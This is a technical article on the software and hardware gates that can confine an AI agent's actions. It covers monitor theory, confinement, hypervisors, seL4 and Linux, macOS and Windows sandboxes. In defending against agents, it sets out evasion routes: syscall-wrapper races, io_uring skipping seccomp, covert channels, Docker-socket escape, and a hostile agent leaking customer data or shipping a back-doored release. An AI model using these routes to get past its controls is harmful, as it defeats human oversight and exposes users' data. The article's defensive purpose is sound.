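# Kernel, hypervisor, key-release and update-channel gates on the actions of AI systems

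## The four gates and the machine they sit in

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the model's commands. Companies use agents to write and repair software, run servers and process documents. This work requires an agent to read files, start programs, use the network and sometimes ship code to other people's machines. These are privileged effects, meaning that a program can produce them only through more privileged software or with a key or credential that someone gives it. A gate is a point where software or a person can allow, refuse or hold such an action before it takes effect.

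Four parts of a computer system can serve as gates on an AI agent's actions: the operating-system kernel, the hypervisor beneath it, the service that releases cryptographic keys, and the update channel that delivers software to machines. Engineers built all four before AI agents existed, to guard against human attackers and faulty programs. They are appealing as controls on agents because they don't rely on the model behaving well. However, they depend on the machines and people that run them, so it is important to know what each gate still guarantees once an attacker, human or AI, controls the machine it guards.

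### From application to hardware

A server runs its software in layers. Applications, including the agent's program, are at the top. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is below them and is the only layer that handles files, processes, memory and devices directly. In a data centre, the kernel usually runs inside a virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software below it, runs one or more virtual machines and controls their memory and devices. Engineers call the virtual machine the guest and the system underneath it the host. The firmware, the built-in code that starts the machine, is below the hypervisor, and the processor, memory chips, disks and network cards are at the bottom.

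The processor itself keeps applications separate from the kernel. *Mechanism*, a textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau, describes how applications run in user mode, with limited access to the hardware, while the operating system runs in kernel mode, with full access. To open a file or a network connection, a program in user mode has to make a system call to the kernel. Most operating systems offer a few hundred of these calls.

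To read a file, a program first calls a library function to open it. This function is often a thin wrapper that, according to Arch Linux's *syscalls(2)*, does little more than copy the arguments into the right processor registers. A special instruction then switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address the kernel chose in advance, so the program cannot choose where it enters the kernel. The "open" call goes to the kernel's virtual file system, which Gooch (1999), in *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System*, describes as the layer that gives programs their file interface. This layer looks up the path name, and the kernel checks whether the user may read the file. The kernel also runs any policy check attached to a hook, a place in its code where such checks run before an operation proceeds. If the lookup and checks succeed, the program gets back a number that stands for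 the open file.

The virtual file system passes the second call, "read", to that disk's own file system, which finds the blocks that hold the data. A device driver then sends the request to the disk. In a virtual machine the disk is usually an imitation, so the request goes to the hypervisor or a helper program beside it, which fetches the blocks from real storage and places them in the guest's memory. The kernel then copies the data to the program and returns to user mode.

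The kernel handled a path and a user, while the hypervisor handled a request for numbered blocks, with no file name attached. If the kernel still had the contents in memory from an earlier read, the hypervisor received no request at all. This is one form of the semantic gap, the difference between what a low-level check detects (a file opened, a block fetched) and what a policy is about (a customer's data leaked). The gap tends to widen with each layer down.

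### How text becomes a system call

The software around a language model makes system calls; the model itself does not. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers, and converts the tokens the model produces back into text. That text is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool. In Bolin's example, the request names the shell tool and gives it the command "cat README.md" and a directory to run it in. Codex then starts a local process, collects its output and appends it to the prompt for the next round. OpenAI's hosted version works in a similar way. The model "only proposes a tool call" (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*), and an orchestrating service forwards the command to a container, a walled-off set of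 processes with its own files.

The software around the model is usually called the harness. It can check every command before running it, but a command's text may reveal very little of what the command does. A simple "cat" makes dozens of system calls, most of them to load itself, and a script can make any number. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that enforces agents' rules in the kernel, gives the example of a "git commit" inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. A guard on tool calls receives only the request to run the script. Checks in the harness may also miss some tools. Bolin notes that Codex's own sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

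Gates lower in the software stack are harder to bypass. An agent still depends on system calls to use files, the network and processes, which is why *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, treats system calls as a critical place to enforce policy. This applies only to what the agent does on the local machine. Some tools, such as a web search run on the model provider's servers, never use the local kernel.

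### Where a policy is decided and where it is enforced

One piece of software can decide whether an action is acceptable and another can stop it. The position paper *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) divides an agent system into reasoning, policy and execution. The model's output counts as a proposal, the policy part authorises or denies it, and the execution part enforces that decision. The design allows unpredictable behaviour in the reasoning but not in the enforcement.

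ActPlane separates the two jobs unusually widely. The agent may write a rule itself, such as one that kills any "git commit" unless the tests have passed, and the kernel enforces it. This lets the agent supply context that the kernel lacks. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their agents and found 1,127 policies about things a computer system could observe. Only 26.4% of these spelled out the commands and paths concerned. Applying the rest requires knowledge of the project or the task, such as what "the full test suite" means. A language-model pipeline labelled the policies and people checked a sample of 100 statements, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general picture.

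ActPlane lets an agent add rules for itself, even though the agent may be hijacked. The agent cannot change or remove rules that a privileged process loaded before it started, and the rules it adds later can only restrict it further. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore remove only the rules the agent added.

The split also gives attackers a second target. If a kernel hook gets its verdict from another program, whoever controls that program controls the gate, even if the hook itself is sound.

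### The reference monitor

The standard for judging any such mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs, a description that fits an AI agent that has gone wrong fairly well. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that implements the monitor.

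1. It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the checker, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always run. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other conditions themselves.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

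Anderson applied these conditions to a working system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating GCOS III itself as the checker would not have met the conditions either. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse at the time, and a number of penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Linux today has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine loads only part of that, but a kernel gate on an ordinary Linux server does not come close to being small enough to analyse, which is the third condition.

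The study also anticipated the hypervisor and update-channel gates. Besides a new secure operating system, it proposed a "shared machine" route, in which a small control program gives each user a virtual machine. It also warned that when the manufacturer maintains the software, nobody can guarantee that an update has not introduced a trap door. It deliberately left some problems out, assuming that the system knows who its users are, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works.

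A guarantee's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Recent work on agents tends to include the kernel in it. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a system for tracking which files an agent's processes touch, explicitly trusts the kernel and hardware at the outset, distrusts the agent's software, and assumes that no attacker has yet gained kernel privileges. Zheng and colleagues list only ActPlane's enforcement engine and the rules loaded before the agent starts, and put kernel compromise out of scope. By Anderson's reasoning, that list is too short, because the engine shares kernel mode with the rest of the kernel and a flaw anywhere in the kernel can compromise it.

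### What each gate sees and can refuse

The kernel gate runs inside the kernel of the machine where the agent works. On Linux it usually uses the Linux Security Modules framework, which *ContractWarden* (2026) describes as a set of hooks covering sensitive operations on files, processes and network sockets. A check at a hook can deny the operation. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates this kind of enforcement the hardest to bypass of the architectures it compares. It also notes that the kernel can detect that a program is connecting and writing, but not that it is sending an email. AARM therefore recommends the kernel gate as a backstop to checks that have more context.

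The hypervisor gate sits one layer below the kernel, outside the virtual machine. It can monitor the machine's memory pages, its requests to disks and network cards, and some of its processor instructions, but not files or processes directly. It can withhold a device, drop network traffic, block changes to a page of memory or stop the whole machine. Because it is outside the guest, it keeps running even when the guest's kernel has been compromised.

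A key-release gate usually runs on a different machine. It releases a decryption key or credential only after a check, often of an attestation (a statement signed by hardware of which software was loaded). If the gate refuses, the data stay encrypted or the login fails. Once it releases a key, it cannot control how the key is used. Xu and colleagues describe a simpler, related design in OpenAI's hosted containers, where the model and the container hold only placeholders and an outbound proxy inserts the real secret when the request goes to an approved destination.

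The update-channel gate is a series of checks, because an update passes from source code through build, signing and a repository to installation. Reviewers examine the proposed change, a signing service receives the finished package, and the machine installing the update checks the signature. Any of them can reject the update. These checks often belong to different organisations, and they protect machines that the agent never accesses directly.

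### A running example

Suppose a company maintains a software library that other firms install. A customer reports a bug and sends a data file that triggers it. The company assigns the fix to an agent running in a rented virtual machine. The agent repairs the code, reads the customer's file to reproduce the fault, runs the tests, opens a network connection to fetch a component the tests need, and publishes a new release.

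| Step | Kernel gate | Hypervisor gate | Key-release gate | Update-channel gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | Sees files opened and written | Sees disk blocks at most | Not involved | Meets the change when the agent submits it for review |
| Read the customer's file | Can refuse by path and process | Sees disk blocks at most | Can withhold the key if the file is encrypted | Not involved |
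| Run the tests | Sees each program start | Confines whatever the tests do to this virtual machine | Not involved | Not involved |
| Open a connection | Can refuse by address | Can drop the traffic | Can withhold a login the far end demands | Can refuse a component with a bad signature |
| Publish the release | Sees one more connection | Sees more traffic | Can withhold the publishing credential or signing key | Can refuse to build, sign, list or install |

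Every step in this example is legitimate, but a harmful version would look much the same from the kernel or hypervisor. A test that uploads the customer's file produces an ordinary file read and an ordinary connection. A release with a back door is published through the same calls as a clean one.

### Five attacker positions

How much protection a gate provides depends on the attacker's position in the system. An agent normally starts as an ordinary program with few rights, and five stronger positions matter for the gates. The host counts as compromised once an attacker controls the kernel or something beneath it.

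1. Administrator rights, with the kernel intact. The attacker can read most files, stop services and install software. None of this need involve a flaw: in Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, using a facility that an administrator has explicitly opened to a user is no security breach. The kernel can still defend itself. The lockdown feature, which Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* documents, blocks the direct routes to the running kernel's memory and loads only kernel modules and replacement kernels that carry a valid signature (or that a separate integrity check vouches for). It switches itself on when a PC or ARM server boots in Secure Boot mode. The gate's own settings may be more exposed than the kernel. ActPlane, for one, gives no assurance against an attacker who gains the right to load programs of the kind its checks consist of, and an administrator ordinarily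 has that right.

2. Control of the kernel. The attacker's code runs in kernel mode and can skip a hook, read any process's memory or falsify the logs. A kernel gate on that machine is no longer tamper-proof. Gates elsewhere still work, but they now receive requests that the attacker makes in the machine's name.

3. Control of the hypervisor, or of the machine's operator, such as a cloud company's staff. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, note that a host traditionally has unlimited access to its guests' data. Confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host, exist to take that access away. Their designers need not think the operator wicked; the host's software simply offers too much to attack. Even then the host can starve a guest of processor time, tamper with data on its way to a disk, or feed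 it a false clock.

4. Hands on the hardware. Someone who can open the case may swap disks, plug in devices or put probes on the wires between processor and memory. Linux's usual threat model covers a little of this, including changes to a disk while the machine is off and attacks through USB ports. It trusts the hardware platform and the firmware.

5. Control of the people or keys that run a gate. The attacker needs no flaw in any machine. A reviewer approves the change, or a stolen key signs the package, and every check passes because every check is working. Anderson's remedy was to demand that everyone who designs or maintains such a system be cleared and "of the highest reliability". An agent that holds its company's release-signing key is in this position from its first day, without having attacked anything.

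## What a monitor can enforce in theory

Anderson's three conditions concern how engineers build a checker, not which policies even a perfect checker could enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits on what any mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it. Those limits apply to every gate that works this way.

Schneider treats a program's run as a sequence of steps, which may be system calls, memory accesses or anything else the monitor can observe. A program is the set of all runs it could produce, and a security policy is a test that such a set passes or fails. The monitor receives one step at a time and either allows it or ends the run. It has no access to the program's text, its future steps or the other runs the program could have produced. These limits place three constraints on the policies a monitor can enforce.

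1. It must judge each run on its own. In symbols, a set of runs Π satisfies the policy exactly when some test p(σ) is true of every run σ in Π.
2. If the beginning of a run fails p, every continuation of it must fail too. The monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program may stop there.
3. A run that fails p must fail after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor never has an occasion to act.

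Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, such as the agent opening the password file. "The agent eventually runs the tests" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has delayed, it might still run them. A monitor can therefore block a release until the tests have passed, but it cannot make the agent run them.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file. It can end a program, but time keeps passing afterward. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because ending the program also ends the count.

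When several monitors of this kind watch the same program, together they enforce all their policies. This is a reason to stack gates, although a second gate adds no protection against a harm that neither policy forbids. Enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any looser one that it implies. A monitor that forbids every run therefore enforces every policy, but it also prevents all useful work.

### An automaton for one rule

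Schneider writes such policies as security automata. An automaton has states, a starting state and rules for moving between states at each step of a program. If no rule covers the next step, the monitor ends the run. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. A version for an AI agent, "no outbound connection after reading file F", needs two states.

| Current state | Agent reads F | Agent opens an outbound connection | Any other step |
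|---|---|---|---|
| F unread (start) | Allow, move to "F read" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
| F read | Allow, stay | No rule: end the run | Allow, stay |

Suppose F is the customer's data file in the running example. The agent starts in the state "F unread" and stays there while it edits the source code. Reading the file moves it to "F read", and it stays there while it runs the tests. When it tries to fetch a component that the tests need, the monitor ends the run, although the agent has done nothing wrong. If the agent had fetched the component before reading the file, it would have failed later, when it tried to publish. To finish the job under this rule, the company has to let a separate program publish the release. That program has never read F, but it publishes whatever the agent gives it.

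The automaton needs only one bit of memory, so it adds little overhead. Deciding what to attach the bit to is harder. If each process has its own bit, the agent can read F in one process and connect from another. When a process's bit is set, the monitor therefore has to set it for each child process and each file the process writes, since any other process could read F's contents from a copy.

### Monitors that edit

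A Linux hook usually refuses an operation with an error message and lets the program carry on. Schneider found that allowing a monitor to notify the program in this way does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors with more powers. A suppression automaton can drop a single action without ending the run, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both.

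A monitor must be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. Without the transparency requirement, enforcement would be trivial, because a monitor could suppress every action of every program.

Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. For example, a rule might require a log entry after every upload. A run violates this rule after the upload but complies again once the program writes the entry. A monitor that can only stop programs must either forbid the upload, which breaks legitimate runs, or allow it and risk that the entry never comes. An edit automaton can hold back the upload until the program writes the entry, then let both through.

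A monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue without the result. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, interactive programs often need an action to return a value before they go on, as most system calls do. A program that has asked for a connection generally cannot send data until the kernel answers. Holding actions back is therefore less useful in a kernel gate than in an update channel, where a package can wait in a queue for days. The monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a password or key it lacks.

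### Why a leak is not a property of one run

No monitor, even one that can edit a program's actions, can enforce exactly the policy "no information about the customer's file leaves the machine", although it resembles the automaton's rule. Suppose program A reads the file and then sends 1 whatever the file contains, while program B reads the file and sends 1 if the customer's name is Smith and 0 otherwise. On Smith's file, both produce the same run: read F, send 1. Only B has disclosed the customer's name, but a monitor that receives only the run must treat the two alike, so it either stops A, which is harmless, or lets B through.

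According to Schneider, whether information flows from one value to another in a given run depends partly on the values in other possible runs. Forbidding more runs can never break a safety property, but it can create a leak. For example, if a monitor ended the run only when the file contained the name Smith, anyone who noticed the run end would learn the name.

Monitors described as preventing leaks therefore enforce a stricter policy than the one their designers want, so that any run that satisfies the stricter policy also satisfies the intended one. The rule about connections after reading F is an example, though only for leaks through connections, and the stopped agent illustrates the drawback of the stricter policy.

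Label tracking is meant to be less blunt. The system marks F as sensitive and passes the mark on to whatever receives data from it, and a gate keeps marked data from leaving. The designer has to decide what counts as receiving. If a process that reads F marks everything it writes afterwards, the gate stops B, but it also stops A, and the mark can soon cover much of the machine. If the mark follows only copied bytes, the gate lets both programs through, because the digit B sends is a constant in B's own code. Engineers building label tracking for AI agents face the same choice, and a language model makes it harder because any word it produces may depend on anything in its prompt.

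A tool that reads B's text before B runs can find the branch that depends on the customer's name. Schneider excludes such tools from his class because they use information about runs that never happen. They may help with a script that an agent has already written, but they cannot analyse commands that the model has not yet produced.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a practical case in which a customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Access control can't protect the data the customer hands over, because the program needs them to do its work. The customer may also never find out about a leak, whereas a wrong answer is at least evidence of the error.

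The first leaks on his list are simple. The program can store the data and return them when its owner next calls it, write them to a file in the owner's directory, or send them to another of the owner's programs. It can also encode data in the bill for its use, since the owner must get a copy. Even a bill in a restricted format can carry a few bits or tens of bits.

A program can leak data through file locks. Some systems do not let one program open a file while another is using it, so a program can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it. With three such files, one for the data and two to signal "sent" and "received", it can pass a stream of bits without writing anything. It can also alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use while an accomplice elsewhere on the machine times how quickly the system responds. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable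 coding makes it reliable as long as the program has any effect on the response times.

Lampson called the system-load route a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication. He distinguished it from legitimate channels, such as the bill, and from storage channels, which include the file locks. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but the program could not call the operating system. Lampson's more practical rule is that any program a confined program calls must itself be confined or trusted. The operating system has to be trusted, because nobody can confine it. For the channels created by the bill and the system load, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines in advance everything that goes into the channel and the operating system enforces this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless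 disk traffic. He expected masking to have a high overhead and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as an alternative with less overhead. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only a little, while closing covert ones carries an unreasonable performance penalty.

In the running example, the published release corresponds to the bill. It has to leave the company, and a hostile agent could encode the customer's data in the order of its functions or the wording of its comments. Masking would require the company to determine the release's contents beforehand, and the company would then have little need for the agent. Covert channels are a current concern for agents too, and researchers have since measured some between agents.

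### When a hypervisor controls the machine

A hypervisor can confine a whole virtual machine only if it controls the processor. Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg published a condition for this in 1974. Their model machine has a supervisor mode, a user mode and a register that sets the range of memory the running program may use. The condition compares two groups of instructions.

- Privileged instructions work in supervisor mode but trap in user mode. A trap means that the processor suspends the program and passes control to an address set in advance.
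- Sensitive instructions can change the mode or the memory allotment, or have effects that depend on the mode or on the program's place in real memory.

According to the theorem, engineers can build a hypervisor for such a machine if every sensitive instruction is also privileged. Adams and Agesen's *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization* (2006) lists three requirements for a hypervisor in this sense. Software must behave as it would on the bare hardware, apart from timing. The processor must execute the overwhelming majority of the guest's instructions directly, and the hypervisor must manage all hardware resources.

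The proof describes how to build a hypervisor that runs the whole guest, including its kernel, in user mode. Harmless instructions execute at full speed. Each sensitive instruction traps, and the hypervisor either imitates its effect on the virtual machine's own state or refuses the requested resources. The processor thus satisfies Anderson's second condition, that the check always runs. The model leaves out input and output devices and interrupts, which a real hypervisor must also control. The theorem's condition is sufficient for building a hypervisor but not necessary.

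Early x86 processors, the family found in most PCs and servers, failed this test. Robin and Irvine (2000), in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, examined all of the Pentium's roughly 250 instructions and found 17 that were sensitive but did not trap. Adams and Agesen, who worked at the virtualisation company VMware, give the example of "popf", which restores the processor's status flags. In supervisor mode it can switch interrupts on or off. In user mode the processor ignores that part of the instruction without a trap. A guest kernel that tries to switch interrupts off in user mode therefore continues as if they were off, and the hypervisor cannot imitate the change because no trap alerts it.

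VMware avoided this problem with binary translation. Its software rewrote the guest's code in small blocks just before they ran, copying most instructions unchanged and replacing those that would behave incorrectly. Starting and shutting down one 64-bit version of Windows XP involved translating more than 229,000 64-bit blocks. Intel and AMD later extended their processors so that a hypervisor could trap what it needed to, although Adams and Agesen found the first version of this hardware often performed worse than translation.

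The theorem covers only control of resources, so a guest can still use the memory and network access that the hypervisor grants in any way. Lampson's system-load channel also remains open, because the theorem makes an exception for timing.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A theorem about hypervisors or monitors does not establish that any particular program meets its conditions. Researchers have proved much of what those conditions require for seL4, a microkernel that provides only a few basic services and leaves drivers and file systems to run outside it as ordinary programs. Its verified code is about 10,000 lines, small enough to satisfy Anderson's third condition.

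The original seL4 proof, finished in 2009, established that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. The researchers later proved, for some configurations, that the machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. According to the seL4 project, further proofs show that in supported configurations the kernel stops an application from changing data without authorisation, from interfering with other applications' access to resources, and from learning their information without permission. The last property restricts information flow, which no run-time monitor can do exactly. A proof can establish it because it covers all possible runs of the kernel at once.

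Nearly all the remaining doubt lies in the assumptions, most of which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out.

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts and nobody has tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, with similar amounts on others, are also assumed correct, including their handling of the processor's caches.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel correctly loaded and in a consistent initial state.
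- Devices that can write to memory directly are either absent or well behaved. In practice, their drivers need proofs of their own.
- The confidentiality proof covers channels through the kernel's own storage but not timing channels.

Configuration matters as much. The integrity theorem holds only if the system's designer has not given isolated components write access to each other. If the designer has, the kernel will allow those writes. Andronick cautions in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily a verified kernel, because the proofs do not cover every configuration.

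By its own count, the seL4 project has found no functional-correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. It has reported defects in boot code, in assumptions about hardware and compilers, and in unverified configurations, such as those for several processor cores or for x86 virtualisation extensions. A hypervisor gate on an ordinary cloud server would probably use both of those features. Even in a fully verified configuration, if engineers ran Linux and an agent in one seL4 component and a gate in another, the proof would cover the isolation between them but not Linux or the gate's policy.

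### The layering argument

In general, a check protects only against what runs above it, so all these results depend on what lies beneath the check. Schneider assumes that the program cannot alter the monitor's state, Lampson's customer trusts the operating system, and the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Robin and Irvine apply the same reasoning to hypervisors that run as applications on an ordinary operating system, where flaws in the operating system undermine the hypervisor's security.

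Whoever controls a layer below the checker can change the checker's memory, decide whether it runs and choose the inputs it receives. The checker cannot reliably detect this by inspecting itself, because that layer also controls what the inspection returns.

Confidential virtual machines also follow the rule, because the processor, which is beneath the hypervisor, protects the guest from it. Key-release services and update channels usually run on other machines, so an attacker on the guarded host is not beneath them. But a key-release service can recognise a request from a compromised host only if something the attacker does not control attests to the host's state.

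A monitor in a low layer can still be attacked from above, because every layer offers services to the one above it and a flaw in those services can let an attacker move down. This is why the size of the lower layer matters, and why proving 10,000 lines of code correct is worth so much effort.

### Paths that the theory takes for granted

The automaton for file F works only if "opens an outbound connection" covers every way of sending data. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the designer must identify them all. An agent might use a connection it opened before reading F, or pass the data to another program that is already online. It might look up a domain name that encodes the data, or write to a folder that another program copies to a server. An automaton that recognises only new connections accepts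 all four while still enforcing its formal policy.

Ligatti and colleagues add that a monitor may be unable to intercept the actions of a program that has direct access to a hardware device. Lampson saw the same difficulty in preventing leaks, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

No theorem lists all the paths by which a program can reach a file or the network. Whether the hooks in a particular Linux kernel cover them all depends on that kernel's code. Engineers have to find out by reading the code, analysing it with tools and attacking it, and a later version may add a path they have not checked.

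## How kernel gates decide on an agent's actions

Linux can refuse a system call at several points, and the check at each point is based on different information. Suppose the agent in the running example has written a test script that tries to open the customer's file at "data/customer.csv". The attempt takes four steps.

1. The script makes the "open" call. The register for the path holds only the address in the script's own memory where the text begins.
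2. If the process has a seccomp filter, the kernel runs it. This small program receives the call's number and the contents of the registers. It can allow the call, return an error, kill the process or refer the call to a supervising program. It cannot follow the address to the path, so it can forbid "open" altogether but cannot tell the customer's file from any other.
3. The kernel copies the path into its own memory and looks it up one directory at a time, following any links, until it reaches the file itself. Along the way it checks the ordinary owner and permission settings.
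4. The kernel calls the Linux Security Modules hook for opening files and passes it the file it has found. Any active security module with a check at that hook can refuse. None can grant access that the ordinary permissions deny.

### Security modules

The security modules differ mainly in who writes the rules and how the rules identify a file. SELinux and AppArmor enforce policies that an administrator writes. SELinux gives every process and file a label and allows only the combinations its policy lists. A file keeps its label when someone renames it. AppArmor gives a program a profile that lists the paths it may use. Profiles are easier to read than SELinux policies, but a path rule does not cover a file under a new name, so the profile also has to control renaming and linking. On common Linux distributions, an agent or other program that a user starts runs almost unrestricted under either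 module until an administrator writes a policy for it.

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without an administrator. The process lists the directories it will need and what it will do in each, and the kernel enforces that list. Every process it starts inherits the restrictions. The original process and its children can all add restrictions but cannot remove any.

BPF LSM lets a privileged program attach small programs to the hooks while the machine is running. Before the kernel loads one, the verifier checks that it will finish and access only the memory it is allowed to use. Faulty security code in a kernel can crash the whole machine, as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed on Windows. The verifier guards against such faults but cannot check whether the policy is right. BPF programs can also keep records between calls, so they can enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as a ban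 on connections after the agent reads a certain file. *ContractWarden* points out that seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock do not express such rules by themselves.

Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes a working example called vigil. Vigil attaches programs to three hooks, which run when a process opens a file, connects to the network or starts another program. Each attached program compares the request with a list of blocked paths or addresses and can return an error before the agent obtains the file or connection. The installation instructions include adding "lsm=bpf" to the kernel's boot options. This option replaces the list of optional security modules, so the line as printed would switch off SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock on a machine that had been using them. To keep them, the administrator has to name them in the same line.

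### Why the kernel checks the file and not the request

Checks that read the path at step 2 have a serious weakness. Security products used to add such checks by wrapping system calls, which means placing their own code in front of the kernel's. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that a program can defeat a wrapper by changing its request at the right moment.

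1. One thread of the program asks to open a harmless file.
2. The wrapper reads the path from the program's memory and approves it.
3. A second thread overwrites the path with that of a forbidden file.
4. The kernel reads the path from the same memory and opens the forbidden file.

Watson demonstrated exploits against three wrapper systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. The flaws let programs gain privileges and evade audit logs, since a log has the same problem if it records the path before the kernel reads it. Edge (2007), in *Exploiting races in system call wrappers*, reported that well-behaved Linux software was not vulnerable, but that other free operating systems allowed and even encouraged wrapping. An agent that can write and run a two-threaded program can try this attack.

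A security hook avoids the race because the kernel has already copied the path and found the file, so the second thread can no longer affect which file the kernel opens by changing its own memory. A seccomp filter avoids it by never reading the program's memory. But a filter can refer calls to a supervising program, which can reintroduce the race if it reads the path and then tells the kernel to carry on. The supervisor is safer if it opens the file itself and hands over the result. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agents on a developer's machine, puts fixed rules in Landlock and seccomp and uses its supervisor only for decisions that depend on what happens during the run.

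Hooks also cover some paths that call filters miss. Linux's io_uring interface lets a program queue file operations in memory it shares with the kernel. The kernel can then open a file without the program making an "open" call, so a seccomp filter that forbids "open" doesn't stop it, but the file-open hook still runs. A designer who relies on seccomp has to forbid io_uring itself.

The same problem exists one layer up, in the agent's harness. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can list commands that should run outside the sandbox. Claude Code matches this list against the command's text, so an entry for "docker" does not match a script that calls Docker internally. That script stays inside the sandbox, so the mismatch is safe. But when a rule forbids commands by their text, the same kind of mismatch can let a forbidden command run.

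### Attaching a policy to one agent

Even a small coding task may start a shell, a version-control program, a compiler and a test runner, and the policy has to cover them all. Child processes inherit seccomp filters and Landlock rules. A BPF program attached to a hook runs for every process on the machine, so it has to identify which ones belong to the agent.

One way to identify an agent's processes is by control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. A new process starts in its parent's group, and the BPF program can check which group a request comes from. This works only if the agent lacks permission to move processes between groups. Vigil instead starts tracking a process when it runs a program with a given name, such as "claude", and adds each child as the kernel creates it. It would miss an agent started under another name.

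Process numbers are an unreliable way to track processes because the kernel reuses them. If a tracked process ends and an unrelated program receives its number, the policy may apply to the wrong program. Vigil removes numbers from its list when processes exit. ContractWarden avoids the problem by attaching its records to the kernel's own process and file objects. A supervisor outside the kernel can hold a process file descriptor, a handle that refers to one process and never to a later one with the same number.

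None of these methods covers work that the agent asks an existing service to do. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the host. The Docker service is not a descendant of the agent, so it starts containers for the agent with its own much wider rights.

The policy must also be in place before the agent starts. A launcher normally creates a new process, restricts it, and then loads the agent's program into it. If the restrictions came later, any process the agent had already started would escape them, and files and connections it had already opened might stay open. Landlock, for example, does not withdraw access to files opened before the restriction.

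A gate that cannot work properly fails closed if it refuses actions and fails open if it lets them through. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* forbids compliant systems from having any mode that fails open. Makers of agent products have often let their gates fail open, because a gate that fails closed stops the user's work whenever a component is missing.

### macOS and Windows

On macOS, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that starts a process under a profile of permitted operations. It does roughly what Landlock and seccomp do together.

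Windows has no equivalent that suits a coding agent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI rejected three existing mechanisms. AppContainer is for applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so the agent would not work on the user's real files, and the Home edition of Windows lacks it. Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files, but marking the project folder as less trusted would let every other low-trust process on the machine write to it.

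OpenAI's first prototype ran commands with a restricted security token, which limited where they could write. When such a process writes, Windows checks the permissions of both the user and an identity that exists only for the sandbox. To restrict network access, the prototype only set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open a connection directly. The current version runs commands as a separate Windows user, and a firewall rule blocks that user's outbound traffic. Setting it up requires administrator rights, which OpenAI had tried to avoid with the first design.

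### Three products

Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses bubblewrap, a tool that builds namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as its files or network, and the process cannot open anything outside that view. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project directory and a temporary directory. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access to those files. They have no direct route to the network, so their requests go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested domain against a list of allowed ones.

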